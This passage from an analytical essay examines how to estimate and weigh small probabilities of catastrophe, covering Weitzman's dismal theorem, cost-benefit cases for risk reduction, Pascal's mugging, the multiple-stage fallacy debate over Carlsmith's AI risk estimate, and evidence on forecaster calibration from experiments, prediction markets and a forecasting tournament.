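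If ln C follows a normal distribution with known mean μ and standard deviation s, then E[M] = β × exp(−γμ + γ²s²/2). This is finite because, as collapses get more severe, their probability shrinks faster than their importance grows. But people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, so they must leave some probability on values much larger than their best guess.

Averaging over all those values turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, under Weitzman's assumptions about what people believe before they see the data. The two look nearly identical in the middle, but the Student-t has a fat tail. Its probability of a very large fall in ln C declines only as a power of the size of the fall, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. For large enough falls, the value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so E[M] is infinite. More observations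 make the tail thinner, but E[M] stays infinite however many observations people have.

Weitzman knew that an infinite willingness to pay was not usable, so he put a floor under consumption. He linked the floor to the value people place on avoiding death, or in this case the end of civilisation. With γ = 2, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption if that value is 100 times annual consumption, and about 0.1 percent if it is 1,000 times. Under his theorem, E[M] rises without limit as this value does, however much data people have. The floor makes willingness to pay finite, but the amount still depends on the floor's level, which nobody knows how to determine.

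Weitzman guessed that eventual global warming had a 5 percent chance of exceeding 10°C and a 1 percent chance of exceeding 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude, but he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss them as too speculative, because the vagueness of the probabilities makes the tail fat.

### Nordhaus's reply

The climate economist William Nordhaus first responded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), arguing that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to cover many real risks. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) develops the reply and includes a practical test. An analyst finds the best policy for events above some probability, then repeats the analysis with rarer and rarer events included. If the best policy eventually stops changing, the analysis still works, though the tail may matter. Otherwise, there is no best policy to find.

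Suppose each tenfold drop in probability comes with a loss twice as large. Each step then adds a fifth as much expected loss as the one before, and the total soon levels off. If the loss instead grows twentyfold at each step, each step adds twice as much expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

Nordhaus objects above all to the utility function, which makes zero consumption infinitely bad when γ is above 1. A society with this function would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. The theorem fails if near-zero consumption is extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

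He also questions the fat tail. He takes data from Antarctic ice as evidence that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C, which would rule out the more extreme warming in the tail. He also points out that the theorem doesn't include policy. If nothing could prevent the worst outcomes, they would have no bearing on what to do, however bad they were.

Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in 1.1 percent of cases. He fitted a power law in which the chance of output dropping below a fraction c of its starting level is proportional to c^a. Most of his estimates of a were around 4, but those for the worst disasters were about 2.3, with wide margins of error.

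He concludes that the tail is too thin for the theorem to apply unless γ is at least a + 1, where a is the tail exponent. That would be correct if a described the probability density, but his estimates describe cumulative probability, so the threshold is a itself. If γ is 2, it only narrowly meets that threshold for the worst disasters. The six decades of national data also include no global collapse, so they provide little evidence about the part of the tail that worried Weitzman.

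Weitzman had already answered the first version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He cared less about the infinity than about how much ordinary results depend on guesses about extremes. Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate model, so if it is unreliable near zero consumption, his recommendation of gradual emissions cuts is in doubt too. Small changes in the damage assumed at high temperatures nobody has observed can also make the recommended policy much stricter.

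Nordhaus is right that the infinite result needs special assumptions, but he accepts that unlikely, extreme outcomes can matter greatly without it, and he lists "robotic enslavement" among the events that deserve attention. Weitzman's point about cut-offs still holds when the expected value is finite. Anyone who reports an expected cost of AI catastrophe should state the worst outcome included and how much the result changes if a worse one is used.

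### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments can justify spending on unlikely catastrophes without appealing to infinite values. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the same methods US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They start from Ord's estimates for the next century of a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

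If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17 percent. At a constant rate, that is 1.85 percent per decade. The two philosophers count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

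They then propose a set of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in three steps:

- A reduction of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
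- At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even with these cautious inputs. It rises to more than 20 times the cost with the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3 percent discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely. The argument barely depends on benefits to future generations, since about 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive.

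The weakest input is the 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement. On the cautious figures, the package breaks even at a reduction of 0.062 points, or about 1 in 1,600. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and alone they would break even at about 1 in 65,000.

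A road safety rule that removes a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for each of 330 million people will almost certainly save about 33,000 lives. The catastrophe package will probably save nobody from a global catastrophe, but it has a small chance of saving well over a hundred million Americans at once. Cost-benefit analysis treats the two as equal if the expected number of lives saved is the same, but people who care about the chance of achieving anything at all may not.

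Shulman and Thornley reject a more extreme use of expected value. Some longtermists (people especially concerned with the long-run future) argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters in a democracy would not accept. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem by limiting spending to roughly what present people would pay for their own safety.

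### When a probability is too small to count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the general problem in a 2009 dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Always choosing the option with the highest expected value therefore seems to be a flawed rule.

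One remedy is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), defends a threshold closer to 1 in 2 quadrillion.

Whether a risk falls below a threshold depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. A 1-in-1,000 risk of an AI catastrophe is well above Monton's threshold, but anyone could divide it into a huge number of more specific catastrophes, each with a probability below the threshold. Thresholds also work badly for groups. If 300 million people each ignore a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, about 3,000 of them die.

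Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas present a deeper difficulty in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Suppose someone is certain to receive a benefit, and we offer to multiply it by 100 in exchange for cutting the chance of getting it by 1 percent of its current value. Each such trade looks excellent, but after about 2,060 of them the chance is one in a billion. A person who wants to avoid that outcome has to refuse one of the trades, however large we make the benefit.

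Limiting how good or bad an outcome can be, as Nordhaus suggests for near-zero consumption, blocks both the mugger's argument and the chain of trades. But once outcomes approach the limit, saving a billion more lives adds almost no value. Another reply is to leave utility unlimited but treat larger promises as less credible, so that the probability falls at least as fast as the reward rises. This works well against muggers, who can name any number they like, but less well for asteroid risks. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

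Impact forecasts rarely need an expected value. In the growth example, a boom can account for half of expected output only if it is large enough to make up for its low probability.

| Probability of the boom | Annual growth needed to supply half of expected output after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45% |
| 1 in a million | 106% |
| 1 in a billion | 190% |

Growth of about 30 percent a year is at the extreme end of what economists discuss, so a boom with much less than a 1 percent chance can't dominate a 20-year forecast of output unless it breaks all precedent. The dispute over tiny probabilities matters mainly for extinction and for claims about vast future populations, where the stakes have no obvious limit.

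A 5 percent probability is far above every threshold mentioned here, and people insure their homes against much smaller risks. The forecaster also reaches much the same conclusion if the estimate is off by a factor of two. If the true chance of the boom is 2.5 or 10 percent, the boom accounts for 55 or 84 percent of expected output instead of 72. When the estimate is one in a billion, nobody has enough evidence to rule out one in a trillion, which would make the expected value a thousand times smaller. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is also far greater than one in a billion.

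## How many separate unlikely developments add up

A forecaster can have a good reason to leave out each of twenty unlikely technologies and still be wrong to leave out all twenty, because the chance that at least one of them is developed may be close to even.

### The complaint about *AI 2040*

A reader made this complaint in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* came out. The AI Futures Project stresses that the scenario is a recommendation to governments, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but world output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70 percent a year. Rodriguez and Cox note that only 8 percent of Americans do paid work by the middle of the decade.

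A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why so many forecasts ignore likely progress in fields other than AI, such as brain-computer interfaces, gene editing to make adults more intelligent, and brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). The reader thought there was a pretty good chance that some of these would work before AI took off, given more than ten years and powerful AI to help.

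In one reply, the authors said that brain-computer interfaces probably won't raise intelligence by the three or four standard deviations the reader had supposed, and that the scenario would have been different if they did. In another reply, one author conceded the general point, saying the team had thought about robots, military technology and lie detectors but had no doubt missed some important developments. That author had barely looked into brain-computer interfaces and found it plausible that they should play a bigger role earlier.

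Someone else asked why "Plan S", a shorter sketch of a much longer pause, left out human enhancement. An author answered that the sketches had less detail, that enhancement seemed less important than others believed, and that it might do harm. The author also didn't want to raise a subject that would upset many readers unless it was truly important. That last reason is no evidence that enhancement is unlikely, though it is understandable in a document meant to persuade.

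The scenario does include one invention of the kind the reader had in mind, reliable lie detection for humans. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, it makes international agreements more stable because anyone planning to cheat needs an excuse for refusing the test. If one invention can help stabilize the central treaty, others that the scenario leaves out might matter as much.

### From one small probability to twenty

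If twenty developments each have an independent 3 percent chance of happening before transformative AI, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.97^20, or 46 percent. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all of them happen or none does, that chance is only 3 percent. The average number that happen is 0.6 in both cases.

Most real lists fall between these extremes because some causes affect many developments at once, most obviously AI that speeds up all research. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of such AI, and each development has an 11 percent chance of happening with it and a 1 percent chance without it. Each still has a 3 percent chance overall (0.2 × 0.11 + 0.8 × 0.01), but the totals change.

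| How the twenty developments are related | At least one happens | Three or more happen |
|---|---|---|
| No two can both happen | 60% | 0% |
| Independent | 46% | 2% |
| AI may speed up all of them | 33% | 8% |
| All happen or none does | 3% | 3% |

The common cause makes it more likely that none of the listed developments happens, but it more than triples the chance that three or more do. It also makes each development evidence about the others. Once one has happened, the chance that AI is speeding up research rises from 20 to 73 percent, and the chance of each of the others rises from 3 to 8 percent.

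The reader's complaint was about a world in which AI is already accelerating science. In this example, the chance that at least one development happens in such a world is 90 percent, so a forecaster who imagines a decade of powerful AI has much less reason to hold everything else constant. But AI would speed up some fields more than others. It might design a brain implant in a week, but surgeons would still need to watch patients for years.

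The arrival of transformative AI is a common cause, since an early arrival leaves no time for anything on the list. The 5 percent annual hazard used earlier for AI is equivalent to a continuous rate of 5.13 percent. A development with a constant rate of about 0.16 percent a year therefore has a 3 percent chance of arriving before AI. Twenty such developments have a combined rate of 3.17 percent, so the chance that at least one arrives before AI is 3.17 / (3.17 + 5.13), or 38 percent, even though nothing else connects them.

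### Kokotajlo's list and its random futures

In 2020, six years before *AI 2040*, its co-author Kokotajlo tried to list such developments systematically. He collected candidates by brainstorming, asking other people, searching online and reading existing lists, including Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions and the projects of DARPA, the US military's research agency. He kept those that seemed plausible and likely to matter for AI safety or policy. He spent little time on each and included doubtful cases, ending up with more than 40 entries.

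Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal then built a button that generates a random future. The user estimates how likely each listed development is to happen in a strategically important way before advanced AI. The program then uses those probabilities to decide at random whether each one happens. Kokotajlo wanted this because people usually imagine a future by choosing one striking feature and adding details that fit it, often inventing a past to justify the ending. He also doubted he could pick events at random in his head with the right frequencies.

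The button treats all the entries as independent. Users have to correct for this themselves, by rejecting a future that seems silly or flipping a coin between two events that contradict each other. Rejecting futures that seem silly could easily bias the results, since a future can seem silly just because it is unfamiliar.

Kokotajlo's alternative method mostly avoids the problem. The user enters the probability of each event over the next five years and generates that period. Before generating the next five years, the user revises every probability based on what has happened so far. A random draw for each year decides whether AGI has arrived. In a trajectory he wrote this way, automation destroys about ten million American driving jobs by 2025, and the backlash leads to a movement to restrict AI and a demand for tools that explain its decisions. The events of the second period thus depend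 on those of the first, but events within the same period are still generated as if they were unrelated, even when they share a cause.

Kokotajlo once concluded from using the button that his probabilities were systematically too high, because the futures it produced were too crazy. With 45 entries at 10 percent each, a typical future contains four or five of them, and fewer than one in a hundred contains none, so someone who finds 10 percent reasonable for each entry may still be shocked by the total.

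But the sense of what is crazy could also be wrong. Some entries on the list have since come true, including software that writes code and AI that helps prove important theorems. Others were expected too soon, such as the loss of ten million driving jobs, which has not happened. The successes so far are mostly in AI itself. Brain emulation and genetic enhancement remain prospects, but six years is too short to judge developments that would take decades.

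### Developments that push in opposite directions

Even a long list of likely developments might not change the median of an AI timeline, because some would speed up AI and others would delay it. On Kokotajlo's list, better chips, research tools, brain-computer interfaces and national AGI projects could all speed it up. A global catastrophe, a stall in chip progress or a general slowdown in science could delay it. Public opinion could do either, since governments might rush to build AGI or come to treat it like human cloning.

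A forecast might leave out ten independent developments that each have a 10 percent chance of happening. Five would bring AI three years closer and five would delay it by three years, so their average effect is zero. If the original timeline has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 years, including all ten raises it only to 10.4 years.

The range of possible timelines widens more if developments of the same kind happen together. If the five accelerating developments share one cause and the five delaying developments share another, the standard deviation rises to 11.9 years, while the average stays the same. AI then has a 10 percent chance of arriving 15 years sooner than expected and a 10 percent chance of arriving 15 years later, except in the rare case where both groups happen and cancel out.

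A forecaster should add this spread only if the original timeline left it out. Ord's long tail probably already allows for wars, bans and scientific stagnation, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out any substantial deliberate slowdown.

The speedups and delays may not cancel out, either. Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, argues that unknown events mostly delay AGI, since a pandemic or nuclear war could disrupt the supply chains it depends on. His argument is stronger when timelines are short. If AGI is due in four years, a surprise can bring it forward by at most four years but can delay it by decades. However, AI that automates AI research would mostly make AGI arrive sooner.

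Whether a development makes AI safer or more dangerous also matters. The author who left enhancement out of Plan S shared the worry that more intelligent people might only build superintelligence sooner, and added that brain implants might make some users slightly insane before scientists had finished a safer version. Even the technology Kokotajlo lists for making promises credible, which includes lie detectors, could destabilise the world through credible threats as easily as it could stabilise it through credible agreements.

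If a technology is equally likely to raise or lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, leaving it out of a forecast does not change the expected risk. But governments can influence which of the two happens, for example by approving only the safer implants. The omission therefore matters more in *AI 2040*, which recommends a course of action, than it would in a forecast.

### The chain of steps behind each development

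The 3 percent in these examples should already account for everything that has to go right. Brain emulation requires a scan of the brain, an accurate model of how its neurons behave, and enough computing power to run both. By 2020 researchers had mapped every connection between the neurons of the tiny worm *C. elegans*, but Kokotajlo noted that they could not accurately simulate its behaviour. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion made the same objection to newer brain-mapping projects, saying the wiring diagram is not what holds emulation back.

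Adult gene editing faces a similar series of obstacles. The edits have to reach enough brain cells and work in a brain whose wiring is already largely fixed. One of the people behind a well-known proposal for it said in the discussion that the proposal was very overoptimistic. They now think the approach needs big breakthroughs in both editing and delivery, and that altering embryos is much more likely to work.

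If an outcome requires five steps, each with a 50 percent chance, multiplying them gives a probability of 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. This is correct if each figure is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones succeeded. People often estimate each step separately instead, and then the product can be far too low.

Suppose a technology has a 50 percent chance of being fundamentally sound. If it is sound, it has a 90 percent chance of passing each of the five steps, and if not, a 10 percent chance. Overall, each step taken separately has a 50 percent chance of success. But the chance of passing all five is ½ × 0.9^5 + ½ × 0.1^5, or about 30 percent, almost ten times the 3 percent we would get by multiplying the five separate chances. After the first success, the chance of passing the next step rises to 82 percent.

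A forecaster who ignores common causes among the steps leading to a single development will therefore underestimate the chance that it happens, while one who ignores common causes across developments will overestimate the chance that at least one of them happens.

### The dispute over multiplying steps

Yudkowsky named the mistake within a chain in *The multiple stage fallacy*. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, and so about 2 percent overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's original figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*. Trump won the nomination. Whatever had helped him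 pass the early stages was likely to help him in the later ones too.

The best-known dispute about the method in AI concerns a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. In the report's shorter version, Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of three claims about the period to 2070: that people will be able to build highly capable AI that makes its own plans, that a safe version will be much harder to build than a dangerous one that still looks attractive to use, and that the dangerous systems will then permanently disempower humanity. The result was about 5 percent.

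Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the same three probabilities at 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that Carlsmith's figure may come mostly from the multi-step format. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50 percent, so whatever the subject, a three-step argument produces about 12.5 percent and a six-step argument about 1.5 percent, and Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between the two.

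That coincidence is weak evidence, because many honest estimates would fall in the same range. Soares's test on himself is more informative. He was on guard against the tendency of added steps to lower an estimate, but when he quickly estimated the six steps of Carlsmith's longer version, his total still fell from 77 to 69 percent, although his opinion of the danger had not changed.

Soares's remedy is to break down the opposite conclusion as well. He imagines someone who thinks humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50 percent), making AI safe is fairly easy (75 percent), and researchers take the problem seriously and competently (60 percent). That person would give survival a 22.5 percent chance. The same cautious way of assigning probabilities can make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely, depending on which one the forecaster breaks into steps.

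Carlsmith replied that some conclusions do need several things to happen. The chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats them is tiny, and multiplying the probabilities is the right way to estimate it. If a hidden factor connects the steps, such as Trump being a good campaigner, the forecaster should make that factor a separate step. He also objected that humanity could survive even if not all three of Soares's conditions were met, for instance if a mediocre research community faced an easy problem. Soares agreed that arguments differ in this respect, but still thought survival needed more things to go right than Carlsmith's method implied.

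Jeff Kaufman has also defended the method. Another of Yudkowsky's examples was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman says he had no motive to add steps, because he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He argues that listing steps makes people think through a large, uncertain question and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate what a project will involve.

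A low product could mean that the method is biased or that the conclusion requires many things to go right, and Sempere suggests giving both explanations some probability. He is uneasy that his social circle expects him to treat Soares's objection as settling the matter. In the five-step example, giving equal weight to the simple product of 3 percent and the connected estimate of 30 percent yields about 16 percent. That seems better than either extreme when nobody knows how closely the steps are connected, but a forecaster who can identify the connection, as Carlsmith proposes, does not need to average the two.

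### Probabilities far below 1 percent

The opposite mistake is to list many ways something could happen and slightly overestimate the chance of each. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains the parallel with the multiple-stage fallacy, which depends on people finding moderate probabilities reasonable. In a list of technologies, 3 percent can feel modest, but at 3 percent each, the chance of at least one of the twenty independent developments is 46 percent. If the true figure is 1 percent each, that chance is 18 percent, and at 0.1 percent each it is only 2 percent.

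Some people think forecasters are much too reluctant to use such small numbers. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues against assuming that an unprecedented disaster must have at least a 1 or 5 percent chance because smaller disasters have happened. According to the essay, probabilities in large systems are often very close to 0 or 1. Twenty fair coins all land heads less than once in a million tries, and forty coins less than once in a trillion. Complicated systems can behave this way too. In a large random network, the chance that some route visits every point exactly once rises from almost 0 to almost 1 within a narrow range of connection densities. The essay adds that past industrial revolutions all ran into diminishing returns long before anything like superintelligence.

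This is a good argument against a fixed minimum, but it does not show that any particular development is nearly impossible. A forecaster may know that the outcome depends on a threshold without knowing which side of it the world is on. If there is a 3 percent chance that the world is on the side where brain emulation is almost certain to work, then 3 percent is the right forecast, even though the true probability is close to 0 or 1. The coin example similarly assumes that the coins are known to be fair. If there is a 1 percent chance that all forty have two heads, the chance of forty heads is about 1 percent, not one in a trillion.

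A related reply is that every forecast depends on one person's reasoning, which could be wrong. From the New World rejects this as closer to theology than to evidence, and says that anyone who doubts a well-supported pattern should produce contrary evidence or identify a definite flaw in the method. That demand is fair when the pattern has a long record in similar conditions, but less fair for an event that has never had the chance to happen, such as a decade of research by AI more capable than human scientists.

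One reader of the essay reached a low overall probability of AI catastrophe by adding up small probabilities for several specific stories, then wondered whether each story had an argument behind it or was included only because assigning zero felt wrong. The same question applies to Kokotajlo's preset probabilities. He spent a few seconds on each and asks users not to take them seriously. If ten of the twenty developments were given 3 percent only out of reluctance to write a smaller number, removing them would cut the chance of at least one occurring from 46 to 26 percent.

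## Do forecasters underweight these effects?

Forecasters who are reluctant to assign very small probabilities will give unlikely technologies too much weight. Critics of AI forecasts usually say forecasters give them too little, but that claim is hard to test as it stands because forecasters can underweight a technology at several points in making a forecast.

Suppose brain emulation has a 5 percent chance of arriving before transformative AI. One forecaster might estimate the chance at 1 percent. Another might estimate it correctly but publish only a median, which would be the same if brain emulation were left out. A third might publish the 5 percent figure, but the government that commissioned the forecast might plan as if the chance were zero.

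These failures need different evidence. To show that estimates are too low, researchers have to collect many past probability estimates and count how often the events happened. To show that summaries lose information, they only need to compare a full distribution with the number people quote from it. Neglect in decisions is the hardest to show, because they have to hold the probability fixed while observing what people do with it.

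### Effects missing from the list

People tend to forget what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this with a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the fullest account of the numbers. One group of students saw six named causes and a catch-all category, "all other problems". Two other groups each saw only three of the six causes and the same catch-all. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged in each category.

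The students moved most of the missing causes' share to the causes still on the page, although students who noticed the gaps should have moved it into "all other problems". The psychologists then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Group and causes omitted | "Other", full list | "Other", short list | What the short list called for | Omitted share that reached "other" |
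|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starter, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starter, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics do better than that in the last column, though only 29 took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found likewise that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by omissions but still did not adjust fully.

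These experiments compared estimates from people who saw a short list with estimates from people who saw the full one, not with counts of real breakdowns. They show that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth, since a long list might make people exaggerate. It is also uncertain why the estimates differ. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations: people don't think of the missing causes, they are unsure which category a cause belongs to, or they trust whoever wrote the list to have included everything important.

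All three could apply to a scenario such as *AI 2040*, whose readers will probably give too little weight to developments it doesn't mention. People tend to shift the omitted causes' share to the named ones. Among the students, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent when the list of causes left out the starter, ignition and mischief. A forecast that names only AI may therefore overstate how much of the coming change AI will cause.

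This is fairly good evidence that forecasters give too little probability to effects nobody has listed, but it isn't evidence that their estimates for the effects they do list are wrong.

### Unlikely events that people do think of

When people consider a specific rare event, they more often overestimate it. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which college students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans died each year from various causes, after hearing that motor vehicles killed 50,000. They guessed 183 deaths from botulism, when the recorded number was 2, and 736 from floods, when it was 205. They underestimated common causes, guessing about 1,500 deaths from diabetes instead of 39,000 and about 24,000 from heart disease instead of 738,000.

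We should expect some of this from people who don't know the answers and guess near the middle of the range. But the kind of death also mattered, since people overestimated dramatic causes and underestimated quiet ones that kill one victim at a time. For example, they thought homicide killed more people than diabetes. Two newspapers had a similar bias. They ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people.

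If technological effects follow this pattern, people will overestimate the risk of a sudden catastrophe and overlook a slow rise in productivity or a gradual loss of shared knowledge. The complaint that forecasters underweight these effects would then be right about late effects but wrong about many unlikely ones. The analogy is loose, since the participants estimated existing death rates rather than future events.

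Prediction markets provide evidence about actual forecasts. Gamblers have long tended to pay too much for outsiders and too little for favourites, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked for it in 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, where a contract pays a dollar if an event happens and a price of 10 cents therefore suggests a 10 percent chance. The study fits the equation

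log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the price in dollars and P is how often events at that price happen. If a is zero and b is 1, prices match reality. If b is above 1, prices sit too close to 50 percent, so unlikely events cost too much.

On Kalshi, b averages 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closes and 1.32 when more than a month remains. With a at zero, a b of 1.32 means events priced at 10 percent happen 5.2 percent of the time. They happen 2.2 percent of the time for political contracts more than a month out, where b is 1.73. So traders seem to overprice unlikely events more when the events are further away, which is the opposite of what the critics of AI forecasts would predict.

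Psychology may not fully explain why contracts on distant events are overpriced. Someone who thinks a 5-cent contract is worthless has to tie up 95 cents until it closes to earn 5 cents, and over several years a savings account might pay more. The overpricing could therefore last even if every trader knew about it.

Other market data show a weaker bias or none. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that online markets priced below 20 percent were close to correct. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined 160 Polymarket contracts priced at 55 percent or less. Their prices implied that 60 would pay out, and 50 did, but the paper concluded that the sample was too small to establish a bias.

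This evidence doesn't settle whether a 3 percent forecast for brain emulation is too high, because Le excludes prices below 5 cents and few contracts last for decades. Very small probabilities are also hard to check in any setting. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 100 unrelated events, and the true chance of each is 3 percent. There is about a one in five chance that at most one of the events will happen, which would make the forecaster look well calibrated.

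One well-established finding suggests that forecasters neglect extremes. When people give a range that they are 98 percent sure contains an unknown number, the number should fall outside it 2 percent of the time. In the experiments Slovic and colleagues review, it fell outside 20 to 50 percent of the time. Seven internationally known engineers once predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did.

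People tend to overestimate the probability of a rare event when asked about it directly, but when asked for a range they are sure of, they tend to make it too narrow. Forecasters usually give AI timelines as ranges, so they could underestimate the chance that transformative AI arrives very early or very late, even if they overestimate the probabilities of named technologies. If the late end of their range is too early, they would also undervalue slow technologies, because they would underestimate the chance that these mature before transformative AI arrives.

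### What the forecasting tournament found

The best record of expert forecasts about AI and other global risks comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made individual forecasts, debated in teams and revised their answers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group changed the other's forecasts much.

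The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports large mistakes in both directions. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Gold-level result in July 2025 |
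| Average chance given to that result and three AI test scores | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The superforecasters' AI results show one big mistake rather than four separate ones. All four questions depended on how quickly AI models improved, so anyone who misjudged that pace would get all of them wrong together. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but this makes the results look worse than they are because it treats the questions as independent.

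That mistake is not evidence that forecasters underestimate slow effects, because AI went from poor at mathematics to gold-medal level in about three years, without anyone having to build factories or wait for children to grow up. Hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines are closer to the technologies critics say forecasters neglect. The same forecasters overestimated carbon capture, one group by a factor of 32 and the other by a factor of 60.

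Faster AI progress can be a reason to give slow technologies less weight. Suppose a forecaster puts the annual chance of transformative AI at 2 percent, then raises it to 5 percent after seeing such results. The chance that a technology needing 25 years will mature before transformative AI arrives falls from 60 to 28 percent. Other things equal, a forecaster who was too sceptical about AI therefore gave too much weight to brain emulation and genetic enhancement. The revision would favour slow technologies only if better AI sped up their development enough to compensate, and for genetic enhancement, AI can't shorten the time children take to grow up.

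The tournament's other results are harder to interpret. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat the crude rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. These results are consistent with people overestimating unlikely events, but they don't prove it. When an event with a true probability of 5 percent doesn't happen, someone who said zero scores better than someone who correctly said 5 percent.

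Some of the small probabilities were inconsistent. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that in a survey of participants after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070, but only a 3 percent chance that it would do so by 2100. Any such growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100, so the second probability can't be lower. When probabilities are this small, an error of one or two percentage points may come from how someone felt when answering, which makes it much less meaningful to argue about whether 3 percent is too low.

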